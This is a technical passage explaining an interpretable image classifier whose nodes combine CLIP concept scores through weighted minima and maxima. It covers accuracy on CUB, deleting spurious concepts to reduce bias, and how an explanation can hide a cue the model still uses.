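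$$C(u) = \sum_j a_j u_j + \sum_{j<l} \big[\, b_{jl}\min(u_j, u_l) + c_{jl}\max(u_j, u_l) \,\big].$$

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The minimum is high only when both concepts are present, and the maximum is high when either is. A large $c_{jl}$ therefore treats two concepts as substitutes. The share of the node that belongs to concept $j$ is its own weight plus half of its weights in pairs:

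$$a_j + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{l \neq j}(b_{jl} + c_{jl}).$$

Nobody tells the model which concepts belong together. The groups form while it learns to predict the class, with a penalty that discourages pairs.

Suppose a node has a weight of 0.5 on "fur", 0.1 on "pet" and 0.4 on the larger of the two. Splitting the 0.4 equally gives shares of 70% for "fur" and 30% for "pet". Showing both words avoids the false precision of a single word, so a reader is less likely to conclude that the model has detected a pet. The reader still can't tell which cue in the picture raised the score.

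The compression can greatly reduce accuracy. With eight nodes for the 200 species in CUB, the model classified only 34.2% of the images correctly. The best of the other methods with the same limit reached 35.8%, but its accuracy varied much more between runs.

Kazmierczak and colleagues can also delete a concept after training by setting all its weights to zero and rescaling the rest. They report that deleting spurious concepts, which someone still has to identify, reduced bias on Waterbirds and CelebA about as well as methods that need retraining or group labels.

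The model may also keep relying on the spurious cue after the word is deleted. For a husky with scores of 0.9 for "fur" and 0.6 for "pet", the node above has a value of $0.45 + 0.06 + 0.36 = 0.87$. Deleting "pet" moves all the weight to "fur", and the value becomes 0.9. If CLIP's score for "fur" also rises when the picture contains a sofa, the model will still respond to the sofa, but the explanation will no longer contain a word that suggests this.
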